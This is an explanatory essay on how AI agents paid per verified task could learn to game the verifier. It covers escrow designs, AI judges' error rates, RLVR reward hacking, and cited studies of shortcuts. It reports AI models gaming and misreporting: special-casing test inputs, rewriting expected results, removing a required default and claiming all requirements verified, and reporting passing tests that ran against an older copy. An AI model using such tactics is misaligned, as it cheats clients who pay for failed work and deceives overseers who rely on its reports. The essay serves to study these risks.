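# How AI agents paid per verified task could learn to game the verifier

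## How a task is posted, checked and paid for

When an AI agent is paid per verified task, someone posts a job and a price, the agent does the job, and it is paid only if the work passes a check. An AI agent here is a software system that finishes a task by taking many steps, such as running programs, searching the web or handing in files. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) treat such agents as market participants that act on somebody else's behalf and can send and receive money.

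Four parties take part. The *client* posts the task and pays for it, and may be a person, a company or another agent. The *agent* does the work. The *operator* is the person or company that runs the agent, which includes choosing the model, writing its instructions and deciding which jobs to take, and keeps what the agent earns. The *verifier*, which may be a program, an AI model, a person or a vote, decides whether the task is complete and triggers payment if it is. Until that decision, a neutral party or a program usually holds the money in *escrow*.

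One client on market.near.ai, a marketplace that pays agents in the cryptocurrency NEAR, offered 20 NEAR for a well-researched blog post of 2,000 to 3,000 words with sources. The listing, *Write blog post: The State of AI Agent Marketplaces in 2026*, drew 12 bids and ended with the status "Completed". A program can check the word count, but judging the research takes a reader who knows the field, and hiring one may well cost more than the post.

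Whoever assigns a job and whoever does it may want different things, which economists call the principal-agent problem. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) think that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but expect this to change in economies where agents act for many people and companies whose aims the client does not know. Pay per task is a simple case, in which the client wants the bug fixed, the operator wants the fee, and only the verifier's verdict ties the fee to the fix.

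### One job under ERC-8183

Ethereum is a public blockchain, a shared ledger that also runs programs, which can hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for such a program, written for jobs that agents do. In it, the party that does the work is the "provider" and the verifier is the "evaluator". Other designs exist, but this one is short and covers little besides payment.

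Suppose a client will pay $20 for a bug fix. The job can be in six states.

| State | Where the $20 is | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Open | With the client | The client funds the job or cancels it |
| Funded | In escrow | The provider submits work, the evaluator rejects the job, or the deadline passes |
| Submitted | In escrow | The evaluator accepts or rejects, or the deadline passes |
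| Completed | With the provider, minus any fees | Nothing |
| Rejected | With the client | Nothing |
| Expired | With the client | Nothing |

The client creates the job by writing a description, setting a deadline and naming one evaluator. It can name the provider then or later. The job is now Open. Once the two sides agree on a price and the client pays $20 into the contract, the job becomes Funded. In its role as client, the client can no longer take the money back before the deadline. The provider fixes the bug and submits only a 32-byte reference to the contract. This could be a hash, which is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file. The fix itself is stored elsewhere, and the contract does not read it.

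Once the job is Submitted, only the named evaluator can accept or reject the work. If it accepts, the contract pays the provider and the job is Completed. If it rejects, the client gets a refund. If it does nothing, anyone can trigger a refund after the deadline. There is no appeal. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that "a malicious evaluator can complete or reject arbitrarily", and suggest reputation scores or deposits for high-value jobs.

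The client may also be the evaluator. Crapis and colleagues argue that having a single evaluator protects the provider, since a client who has seen the work cannot withdraw the payment. That protection disappears when the client fills both roles, because the client can then read the fix, reject it, recover the $20 and quite possibly keep the fix. An evaluator under the operator's control could instead approve a bad fix and release the payment.

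The sample code that comes with the draft also lets the platform pay the evaluator a percentage of the price, but only when the evaluator accepts the work. With a 5% fee, the evaluator earns a dollar for accepting the $20 bug fix and nothing for rejecting it. The fee is optional, but it is hard to defend paying a judge this way.

Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure*, ran the unchanged contract on a local copy of Ethereum's software. The job was to compute the hash of a document, which has only one right answer. When the evaluator could decide as it liked, the contract paid for all 12 wrong submissions and only 8 of the 16 right ones. The researchers set up the conditions themselves, so these are not failure rates from a live market, but they show that nothing in the contract stops a bad verdict. The researchers then replaced the evaluator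 with a program that checked the answer. The contract paid for none of the wrong submissions, but half of the right ones still went unpaid because the provider could not start the check. When the provider could start it, the contract paid for all 16.

*VCAP* (Stone, 2026), a proposal with much the same parties, keeps the money in escrow if the verifier has not answered in time (30 minutes by default) and lets a human reviewer decide. This is better for the provider but takes up a person's time. In the *ERC-8183* thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum, one critic argued that payment should be the default, since disputes ought to be rare in a healthy economy. Another wanted a path from Rejected back to Funded, so that a provider whose work needed a small revision could try again. The draft represents the evaluator only as an address, but a third participant, who had run a similar system since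 December 2025, thought that most of the complexity was in the evaluator, especially for research and creative work.

People already use the design with small amounts of real money. A developer reported in the same *ERC-8183* thread that a version had been live since April 2026 on Base, a network built on top of Ethereum, and described a complete run of five transactions.

### How much of this work there is

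*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 agent identities on 3 August 2026 in ERC-8004, a register that spans 26 active blockchains. ASPERN's undated live tracker, *Where agents are being paid*, lists 588,846. But a registration is weak evidence of a working agent, because *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only 3% to 15% of registrations, depending on the blockchain, listed a live service.

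ASPERN puts the total that agents have ever paid one another at about $1.0 million, less than two dollars per registration. It also counts 411,027 jobs between agents on Base. If the total covers those same jobs, the average payment is about $2.40 per job.

Other counts differ, sometimes widely. RNWY, a site that rates agents, counted 3,230,772 jobs up to March 2026 on Virtuals alone. Virtuals is a platform on Base where agents hire one another, and RNWY found 27,441 addresses hiring and 2,091 doing the work. RNWY's job count is eight times ASPERN's, though the two may well define a job differently. The designers of ERC-8183 put the value of trade on Virtuals at over $3 million, a figure that *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) repeats with the warning that it is unaudited. Divided by RNWY's count, that is roughly a dollar a job. None of these totals deserves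 much confidence on its own, but they all suggest that the typical job is tiny.

The reported numbers are much larger for x402, a protocol through which agents pay for data and web services. Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million x402 payments on Base in 30 days, worth $639,049, or an average of 5.5 cents each. These payments are not for verified jobs, and many are not real purchases. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced $44.1 million of x402 payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, and found that 54% of the value had gone from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop. Only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service that they could name. The value of genuine trade is largely unknown, somewhere between that amount and $20.3 million.

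Trends.vc's *How AI Became Worth Less Than The Workers It Replaced*, a podcast episode about September 2026, also describes many agents and very little money, though a podcast is thin evidence. It tells of an operator whose agent completed 192 tasks overnight on a board called TaskMarket but had no money it could spend by morning. The board's homepage showed 32,000 agents online and about $2,400 paid out since launch. That is about 7.5 cents per agent, compared with roughly $1.70 per registration in ASPERN's figures. Companies are still entering the business. In June 2026, for example, the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched a marketplace where agents hire each other, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). All these figures exclude agents that work under ordinary company contracts, whose payments appear on no public ledger.

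### What can serve as a verifier

When a job pays a dollar or two, nobody can pay an expert to spend an hour checking each result. The check has to cost less than the work, usually far less, which limits what it can cover. Tomašev and colleagues use "verifiability" to mean how hard and expensive it is to confirm a task's outcome. They class mathematical proofs and formally checked code as easy to verify and open-ended research as hard.

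For software, the obvious verifier is a set of tests that run the new code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Programs can check some other kinds of work too. One type of check in Stone's proposal opens a web page and looks for a given piece of text, which costs almost nothing but confirms only that the text is there.

When no program can tell whether work is good, markets use an AI judge, a language model that reads the result and gives a verdict. Google Cloud's customer story *Virtuals Protocol* describes an AI evaluation that decides whether a job on Virtuals ends as completed or rejected. On Arc Job Board, which runs ERC-8183 on a test network, Google's Gemini model compares the work with the brief and recommends a verdict, which the evaluator then signs.

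A client can also judge work by how customers respond instead of inspecting it. A support agent might earn its fee when the customer gives a good rating or when the ticket stays closed. For bulk work, such as labelling ten thousand images, the client can mix in questions whose answers it already knows and use the agent's accuracy on those to judge the rest of the batch. Several verifiers can also vote on whether to accept the work. One participant in the *ERC-8183* thread, who is building open-source verification software, described a contract that accepts work only when three or more independent AI models agree.

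Someone has to choose among these. Stone warns that a marketplace that controls the verifier has a conflict of interest, because it can influence who gets paid, and recommends outside verifiers that both sides agree on. The same proposal includes an optional setting that lets the provider vouch for its own work and skip the automated check.

### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

A *false accept* is a verdict of "complete" on work that does not do what the client wanted, so the client pays for a failed task. A *false reject* is a verdict of "not complete" on work that does what the client wanted, so the operator bears the cost of the job without receiving the fee. Making a check stricter usually reduces false accepts but increases false rejects.

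Sun and colleagues measured both on AI judges. They took 120 answers to written requests. People had already rated the answers for helpfulness, and by those ratings 48 were good enough and 72 were not. Each model then scored the answers without seeing the human ratings. The results for four models from the Qwen family follow.

| AI judge | Poor answers approved (of 72) | Good answers not approved (of 48) |
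|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 | 25 |

The smallest model approved nearly every answer. The most cautious one still approved more than a fifth of the poor answers and rejected over half of the good ones. Three of the four models are small, and stronger judges may well do better. A helpfulness rating is also a looser standard than a contract. But nobody wrote these answers to fool a judge, so the table shows how often the models err when no one is trying to exploit them.

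Sun and colleagues then fed the verdicts from their whole set of judges into the ERC-8183 escrow, and all 3,840 settlements followed the verdicts, including the wrong ones. The ledger records that an evaluator approved a reference to some work, and that record can look the same whether the work was good or worthless. Counts of completed jobs, such as RNWY's, therefore cannot show how many were false accepts.

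### Goodhart's law and the $20 bug fix

Errors of this kind would be tolerable if they fell at random, but Goodhart's law gives reason to doubt that they will. According to the law, which comes from a point the British economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975, a measure stops being a reliable guide once people gain by scoring well on it. The number of x402 payments is a recent example. Observers had read it as a sign that agents were trading, but intermediaries cover the transaction fees, so anyone can inflate the number by sending money in circles. Ling and colleagues calculated that about $355,583 in fees would reproduce all 136.7 million payments in their data, and they call the count a "Goodhart metric".

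When agents are paid per verified task, the verifier's verdict determines whether they get paid. *Gaming* means getting paid through a false accept that the agent or its operator sought or learned to produce. Machine-learning researchers call this *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well on its reward without doing the intended task.

In the earlier example, a client offers $20 for a bug fix. If the verifier is a set of tests, an agent can do the job honestly by finding the cause and repairing it, or it can take a shortcut, such as a patch that produces the right output for the inputs the tests are likely to use but leaves the bug in place. The numbers here are invented but not extreme.

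| | Cost to the operator | Chance of passing | Average payment | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | $8.00 | 90% | $18.00 | $10.00 |
| Shortcut | $0.50 | 60% | $12.00 | $11.50 |

The shortcut fails four times in ten and still earns $1.50 more per job. Write V for the price, p and q for the chances that honest work and the shortcut pass, and c and s for what they cost. Honest work earns pV − c on average and the shortcut earns qV − s, so the shortcut pays better whenever

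c − s > (p − q) × V.

In this example, the shortcut saves the agent $7.50 but loses it an average of $6, because it fails 30 percentage points more often on a task that pays $20. A test suite can therefore be quite good at distinguishing the shortcut from proper work and still leave the shortcut more profitable.

By the same formula, the two options would earn the same if the shortcut's chance of passing fell from 60% to 52.5%, if the chance for honest work rose from 90% to 97.5%, or if the price rose to $25. False rejects encourage gaming, because each good fix that the tests wrongly fail makes honest work less profitable. A higher price favors honest work because the honest agent gets paid more often. The formula assumes that nobody looks at the work again after payment and that the operator has nothing else to lose, which audits and deposits are meant to change.

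Profit per job may understate the incentive to take the shortcut. An operator with a fixed computing budget and plenty of open jobs would care about profit per dollar spent, which is $1.25 for honest work and $23 for the shortcut. The client pays $12 on average for each shortcut and gets nothing. If it goes by the test results alone, it sees an agent that succeeds six times in ten, and it can't tell that the bug is never fixed.

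## How payment comes to shape what an agent does

An agent can end up taking the $11.50 shortcut without wanting money or even knowing that anyone pays for the job. It only takes a process that keeps whatever passed the check and drops the rest, and four such processes are plausible. An operator may train its model on a reward that copies the paid check. It may run many agents and keep the ones that earn the most. An agent may try several approaches during a job, or keep notes between jobs, and repeat what passed. Finally, the model may bring habits from training done long before anyone offered it a job.

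There is little evidence so far that telling the agent about the money influences what it does, though this looks like a more direct way to influence it.

### Telling an agent about its bonus

In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) gave two real models 60 short office tasks, such as finding a free slot in several calendars or answering a question from a set of documents. A program checked every answer. The instructions were neutral in half the runs and in the rest added that "your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success". Su also varied the resources, so that some runs used a small model with one attempt, while others allowed a retry after a failure and sent the more valuable tasks to a larger model with more room to think. Each of the four combinations of instructions and resources covered all 60 tasks, for a total of 240 runs.

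With the small model, 54 tasks succeeded under the neutral wording and 52 under the bonus wording, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62). With the extra resources, all 60 tasks succeeded under both wordings, at nearly five times the cost. The models falsely claimed success at most once in any combination.

Three of the four kinds of task in this small experiment were so easy that every run got them right, so the comparison depends on only 15 scheduling tasks and could have missed a moderate effect. The models also weren't actually paid. Su argues that a statement about pay is only text unless it changes what the agent can do or what it gets. The result is consistent with that view but doesn't prove it.

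Su then simulated a long-lived agent working through 3,000 tasks, 20 times under each of four arrangements, and measured gaming as the share of claimed successes that were false. That share was 0.333 both with a fixed prompt and when the agent earned a bonus for every success it claimed. It fell to 0.148 when the bonus required a check. It was 0.115 under the full system, which also tracked the agent's record, widened its permissions as it proved itself and gave difficult jobs to stronger models.

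These numbers are very weak evidence about real agents, because the simulated agent's response to checking is a formula that Su wrote. Given the chance to over-claim, the agent does so with probability σ(1.5 − 2.5km), where k is the level of checking from 0 to 2, m is how checkable the task is from 0 to 1, and σ is a standard function that turns any number into a probability. The result is 82% with no checking and 3% with the strictest checking of a fully checkable task. The formula does not include the size of the bonus, so the simulation could not have shown that pay increases gaming. Most of the fall also probably comes from using stronger models rather than from checking, since stronger models fail less often and so have fewer failures to misreport. When Su removed the checks from the full system, the rate rose only to 0.137.

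### Training on a copy of the check

Payment shapes an agent's behavior much more strongly when the agent is trained on it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has become a main way to improve language models at reasoning tasks such as mathematics and code, as Gupta and Joshi explain in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies.

1. The training program gives the model a task, say a bug to fix, and the model writes several answers, say eight.
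2. A verifier gives each answer a score of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation of the scores. The result is the answer's "advantage".
4. The program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one become less likely.
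5. It moves on to the next task and starts again.

Suppose that two of the eight answers repair the bug, one passes the tests without repairing it, and five fail. The average score is 0.375. Each answer that passed, including the fake fix, has an advantage of about +1.29, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.77. If all eight answers pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

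RLVR therefore selects for whatever kind of answer passes. An operator paid for bug fixes that pass a test suite has an obvious reason to train its agent on similar test suites, although money is not part of the training procedure itself. A score of 1 has the same effect in step 4 whether it came from a practice run or an escrow contract. The training experiments described below all used practice rewards, and it is not known how often operators train on the checks that determine their pay.

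### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* that released models passed a check without doing the work. Each task describes some trains, including the cars each one pulls and whether it is heading east or west. The model is instructed to find the underlying pattern and write a rule that explains which trains go east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier applies the rule to the same trains and checks that it gives the correct direction for each.

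An answer that just lists the eastbound trains, such as train 0 and train 3, also passes, but it explains nothing and is useless for classifying a new train. Some answers disguised the list as a rule. GPT-5, for instance, wrote that a train goes east if it has any one of a long series of specific cars.

To tell the two apart, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars, left their colours and other properties alone, and ran the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list that mentions train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed under the old names and failed under the new ones. Each model attempted 1,000 tasks, 250 of them in the hardest group.

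| Model | Shortcuts, all 1,000 tasks | Shortcuts, 250 hardest | Real rule found, 250 hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 368 | 184 | 3% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 83 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 32 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models | 0 | 0 | 1% to 7% |

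A client who used this verifier to pay GPT-5 Nano for the hardest tasks would have bought about 192 "rules" and received roughly eight.

Helff and colleagues presume that every model that took shortcuts had gone through RLVR, but they can't be sure because OpenAI does not disclose how it trained the GPT-5 models. The comparison suggests a link between RLVR and shortcuts, though two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR took none. Of the OLMo models, only OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training, began to take them.

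Their training experiment is better evidence of a cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model identically, except that one was scored by the original verifier and the other by a verifier that renamed everything first. With the original verifier, the score on the original check and the score after renaming rose together until about step 250, then diverged, with a gap of about 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. No gap appeared with the renaming verifier. Each run took about 48 hours on 64 processors, so the model began using the shortcut after roughly a day.

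### Why random errors do less harm

All verifiers make mistakes, and a fair amount of research suggests that training can still work despite them. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on simple Python problems while deliberately reversing some of the verdicts. When each group of answers had a 20% chance of having all its verdicts reversed, the model scored within one percentage point of the 0.890 it reached with a clean verifier. At 30% the loss was about two points, and at 40% performance dropped substantially. These estimates are imprecise (at 20% the true loss could be nearly three points), and reversing verdicts on single answers lowered the score more, by about four points at a rate of only 10%.

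Reversing every verdict in a group flips the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability f, an advantage of A becomes, on average, (1 − f)A − fA, or (1 − 2f)A. When f is 20%, training still pushes the model in the right direction, but at 60% of the strength. More generally, if the verifier wrongly accepts a share a of bad answers and wrongly rejects a share b of good ones, and neither share depends on what else is in the answer, the training signal is multiplied by 1 − a − b. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that errors mainly slow learning when this factor is above zero, while at zero the model doesn't improve and below zero it learns to give bad answers.

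By that formula, even the smallest Qwen judge that Sun and colleagues tested, which approved 57 of 72 poor answers, would still provide a training signal at an eighth of full strength. This holds only if its mistakes are random, and there is no reason to think they are. Plesner and colleagues generated new random errors each time a task came up, and they say their result does not cover a verifier that keeps making the same mistakes.

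In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using verifiers with deliberate blind spots. Random errors delayed learning, and so did a verifier that rejected correct answers in a certain format, because the models learned to avoid the format. Then they made the verifier accept any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model started its answers with it, kept doing mostly sound arithmetic and stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write text that looked like Python code and make up the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct verifier.

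The effect of a verifier's errors on training depends on what a wrong answer can earn. Suppose a correct answer earns 1.0 and a verifier passes 20% of wrong answers at random. A wrong answer then earns 0.2 on average whatever it contains, and the only way to earn more is to be right. Now suppose another verifier passes just 1% of the wrong answers a model currently gives, but they are all of one kind, and that kind always passes. Those answers earn as much as correct ones, so training makes them more common and the verifier's error rate climbs from 1%. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse completely even when the verifier accepted very few wrong answers at the start.

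The same applies to the $20 bug fix. Whether cheating pays depends on the chance that the *best available* shortcut gets past the verifier, and the verifier's average error rate is a poor measure of that chance.

### Leaky tests and padded explanations

Repeatable errors do not always grow, though. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in a widely used set of Python problems. Each problem originally had about three tests, and a later project added roughly a hundred more. Zhang registered the main predictions and the analysis before collecting the data, then trained small models against either the original tests or the added ones.

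The models trained on the original tests collected 8.37 points more reward. On new problems scored with the added tests, they did only 0.20 points worse, and the data made a gap of more than 0.75 points unlikely. The share of rewarded answers that failed the added tests stayed flat over 400 steps. Zhang examined all 2,821 such answers from the main model and judged 48% of them to be truly wrong. The others included correct programs that a faulty added test had rejected. The models had already produced the same wrong outputs before training, so the leaky tests seem to have rewarded mistakes the models already made and not to have led to new ones.

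Helff and colleagues saw a shortcut take over, but Zhang did not. One probable reason is that a model that discovers the trick of listing the trains can use it on every task. The Python errors had no such common trick. In the problem that produced the most of them, all 55 wrong programs were different. Zhang's models were also small, at 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones might find more shortcuts. Zhang's result should only partly reassure a client, because a client with leaky tests pays for bugs from the first job, whether or not the model ever learns to produce more of them.

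*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer case of damage, in an unusual setting where the true score could be computed exactly. The study used programs that decide whether to allow or block an action based on ten facts, such as the tool, the target and the user's role. These facts can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a computer to check them all and establish which facts settled each decision. A model had to explain the decisions, and the true score rewarded naming the facts that mattered and penalised naming others.

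Training on the true score raised it from 0.731 to 0.871 on average. The researchers also tried training on an easier check, which measured only whether the facts in the explanation were enough to settle the decision. The model responded by padding its explanations, in one case naming eight facts where three were enough. It scored 0.940 on the easier check, while its true score fell to 0.667. When the researchers repeated this ten times with other software and models, the easier check did harm every time, clearly in seven, but the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, well below the original 0.218. They tested several explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it.

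Random errors also did harm in this setting. When the check had a 15% chance of misreading each of the ten facts, so that about four in five explanations had at least one fact misread, the true score ended at 0.678, hardly better than with padding. But the score from the noisy check was only 0.515, which would make anyone watching it suspect a problem, whereas the score from the padding check would have looked very good.

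Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the people running the training cannot tell from the training record alone, however complete it is, whether the verifier has accepted wrong answers. The record contains tasks, answers and verdicts. An accepted answer has a verdict of 1 whether it is right or wrong, so training proceeds identically in both cases and leaves the same record. No program that reads only the record can tell the two cases apart, so somebody has to check a sample of accepted answers by other means.

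Quality can fall while scores rise. If the pass rate goes from 60% to 80% while the share of passing answers that are wrong goes from 10% to 40%, correct answers fall from 54% of the total to 48%. Moya and colleagues also show that the problem can reinforce itself, because a larger share of wrong answers contributes more to the next adjustment of the weights, although other effects of training can counteract this. An operator that trains on its own payment history faces the same risk.

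### Keeping the agents that earn most

Payment can also shape what agents do without any training. An operator can run many agents with different models, instructions and tools, then shut down the lowest earners and copy the highest. This selects whole combinations of model, instructions and tools, and it favours those that earn through shortcuts as readily as those that earn through good work.

How fast the shortcut spreads depends on what the operator compares. Suppose that one agent in a hundred takes the shortcut in the bug-fix example, and that each month the operator hands out jobs in proportion to past profit per job. The shortcut earns 15% more than honest work, so agents using it would have more than half the jobs after 33 months. It would take only two months if the operator compared profit per dollar of computing, which was $23 for the shortcut and $1.25 for honest work. Chance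 also makes the difference harder to see. Because each job pays either $20 or nothing, the operator would need about 235 jobs from each agent before a difference of $1.50 per job stood out clearly. A busy operator could collect that many within days and still not know why one agent earns more.

*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes a simulated market with this kind of selection. Its 25 agents, based on five models, posted jobs, bid for them, did them and paid one another. Every six rounds, the market removed the poorest agent and copied the richest. The winning bidder always got half its price, and the agent that had posted the job looked at the work before deciding whether to pay the rest.

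When agents traded with each other, each completed task produced 1.58 times as much value after computing costs as when agents did their own jobs. But the paying agents judged middling work poorly, and they underpaid 14% of the work that was objectively adequate. Instructions to be honest did not reliably reduce such disputes. When Liu and colleagues removed three agents every three rounds, a sixfold increase in turnover, both the quality of the work and the agents' wealth fell sharply. The experiment shows that harsher selection on earnings can lower quality, but it does not show that gaming was the cause, because the researchers did not measure whether any agent learned to pass off bad work as good.

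### Trial and error on the job

An agent can also adapt within a single job. If the client lets it resubmit, it can learn something about the check from each rejection. With up to three independent tries, the shortcut that passes 60% of the time and costs 50 cents a try would pass 94% of the time and earn $17.94 on average. An honest agent whose fixes always passed would earn $12. Real tries are not independent, since the same patch will fail the same test again, but an agent that can read the error message can use it to choose its next attempt. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated attacker that had to get a patch known to be wrong past the tests for real software bugs. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with one attempt and on 28.5% when it could keep trying.

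Under ERC-8183, a rejection ends the job. One forum participant wanted a path back to the Funded state, which would let agents try again without penalty. But an agent limited to one official attempt can still practice in private. If it has a copy of the tests or a similar AI judge, it can write ten versions and submit the one that scores best. Zhang cites an experiment in which picking the best of several answers inflated an AI judge's scores much as training did, even though the model did not change.

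More thinking has a similar effect. GPT-5 Mini took no shortcuts on the train tasks at low effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high. It also found far more real rules as effort increased.

Agents with a memory can carry what they learn from one job to the next. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) simulated a gig market in which agents saw the results of recent rounds and chose whether to bid for work or train a skill. The agents adapted to the pay rules without any change to their weights. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, won 93% of its bids by asking for little more than half the advertised budget on average. When the market published the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut one another and trained less, and winning bids in later rounds averaged 61% of the budget instead of 71%.

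Lower prices can strengthen the incentive to game the verifier. A price cut of that proportion would reduce the payment for the $20 bug fix to about $17.20 and increase the shortcut's advantage over honest work from $1.50 to about $2.35.

Chiu and colleagues then replaced the flat fee with pay tied to the quality of the work, and their measure of the clients' benefit rose from 0.31 to 0.66. This is the best result for incentives in any of these experiments, but it depends on the simulator knowing the quality of every job, which no real client does. If the client judged quality with a weak check, the same contract would pay agents for passing that check, even when the work was poor.

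These agents responded to pay and Su's did not, but Su changed one sentence in the instructions, while Chiu and colleagues changed which actions succeeded and let the agents see the results. Neither Chiu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues, whose agents kept written notes, looked at whether agents use memory to get bad work past a check. If they do, it could happen within a handful of jobs. An operator could probably spot it by reading the notes, which are in plain language, but the client would see only the finished work.

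### Habits from earlier training

The released models listed trains even though Helff and colleagues offered them no reward and gave them only one attempt at each task. Something in the developer's training had already selected for that behaviour, so an operator who rents such a model gets it from the first job without having chosen it. The developer is best placed to notice the behaviour, with something like the renaming test, since the operator has little reason to look as long as the payments arrive. Other researchers have caught coding models overwriting the tests they were supposed to pass, which is harder to mistake for a legitimate solution.

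These habits can begin before reinforcement learning. The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment were already present before that stage started, and Moya and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning can amplify cheating that a model learned from earlier training on examples.

Some evidence suggests that the habit also spreads. Zhang and Su both cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that models that learned to cheat on their reward in a developer's real training environments went on to misbehave more broadly. If the same holds for paid agents, an agent that has learned to fool a test suite could also be less trustworthy on jobs without one. Zhang doubts that ordinary leaky tests carry the same risk, because a program that slips through them is usually an honest attempt and contains nothing that looks like cheating, but MacDiarmid and colleagues did not test this. Retraining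 may not remove the habit. In another experiment Zhang cites, a model trained on a corrected reward cheated only 3% of the time but kept the ability to cheat.

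## Tests and other programmed checks

Suppose the $20 bug is that a shop's checkout software ignores discount codes typed in lower case. A test suite for the repair might contain these three tests.

| Basket | Code entered | Correct total | Total before the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | SAVE10 | $45 | $45 |
| $50 | save10 | $45 | $50 |
| $50 | None | $50 | $50 |

The verifier applies the agent's patch to a copy of the software, runs the three baskets through it and accepts the work if every total is correct. The save10 test fails before the repair and must pass afterwards. The other two tests already pass and must keep passing, so that the agent doesn't get paid for a repair that breaks something else. A run takes seconds and costs almost nothing.

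But the verdict depends only on the totals for those three baskets, not on how the agent produced them.

### Three ways to pass without doing the job

An agent can pass without doing the job if it does only what the tests require, finds the answer instead of working it out, or interferes with the check.

A patch that adds a special rule for the exact text "save10" passes all three tests, but a customer who types "save20" still pays full price. In the experiment by Helff and colleagues, the models that listed trains instead of finding a rule did much the same thing.

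Other programmed checks have this weakness too. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from evaluations of recent models. One task required a program whose image matched a reference with a score of at least 0.99. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 0.988, so it added a special correction for parts of a single row of pixels, which raised the score to 0.994. In another task, GPT-5.6 Sol had to write a program that beat others in a simulated battle, where the random numbers depended on the programs' own code. It tried versions that differed only in a number with no effect on how the program played, and kept the luckiest. In the results quoted in the paper, these versions won anywhere from 23 to 40 of 100 rounds.

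Sometimes the tests conflict with the client's request. In one task, the instructions said that a missing version number should default to "1.0". Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, added this default, then removed it after seeing that some older tests expected a blank. The software passed the tests but did not do what the instructions asked, and the model reported that it had verified all the requirements.

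Obtaining the answer is harder to judge. If the checkout software is open source, its maintainers may already have published a repair that the agent can copy. Many clients would be happy with that, as long as the licence allows it, because the shop ends up with a working checkout. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CheatBench*, a benchmark of cheating by AI agents, that consulting an existing solution can be fine in everyday work but cheating in an interview. Finding the answers to the *tests*, such as a file that lists the correct totals, is worse for the client because it only helps the agent write a better special rule.

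An agent could interfere with the check by changing the test's expected total for save10 from the correct $45 to $50, deleting that test, or making the testing program report success before it has run anything, all without fixing the checkout. This works only if the agent can alter the check or the client relies on the agent's own report of the results. In one run that Luo and colleagues describe, the instructions said the tests were finished and needed no changes, but the agent rewrote some of the expected results anyway. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that its change had broken a test, found that the tests still passed on an older installed copy of the software, and reported that all tests passed.

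The earlier profit calculation assumed that a shortcut would pass 60% of the time. An agent that can read the three checkout tests can fit its special rule to them and pass every time. The shortcut would then earn $19.50 per job, compared with $10 for honest work.

### Passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a visible test suite can overstate software quality. It gave coding agents 30 large programming jobs, from a file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see one set of tests, each checking a single feature, and run it as often as they liked. A hidden set tested the same features in combination. For a database, for example, the visible tests joined two tables, grouped rows and filtered the groups in separate queries, while a hidden test might do all three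 in one.

The hidden tests checked only requirements stated in the written instructions, and each job had a reference program that passed both the visible and the hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues could therefore use the difference between the two pass rates to measure how much the visible pass rate overstated the quality of the work.

Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower than on the visible tests, depending on how the researchers organised repeated attempts. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

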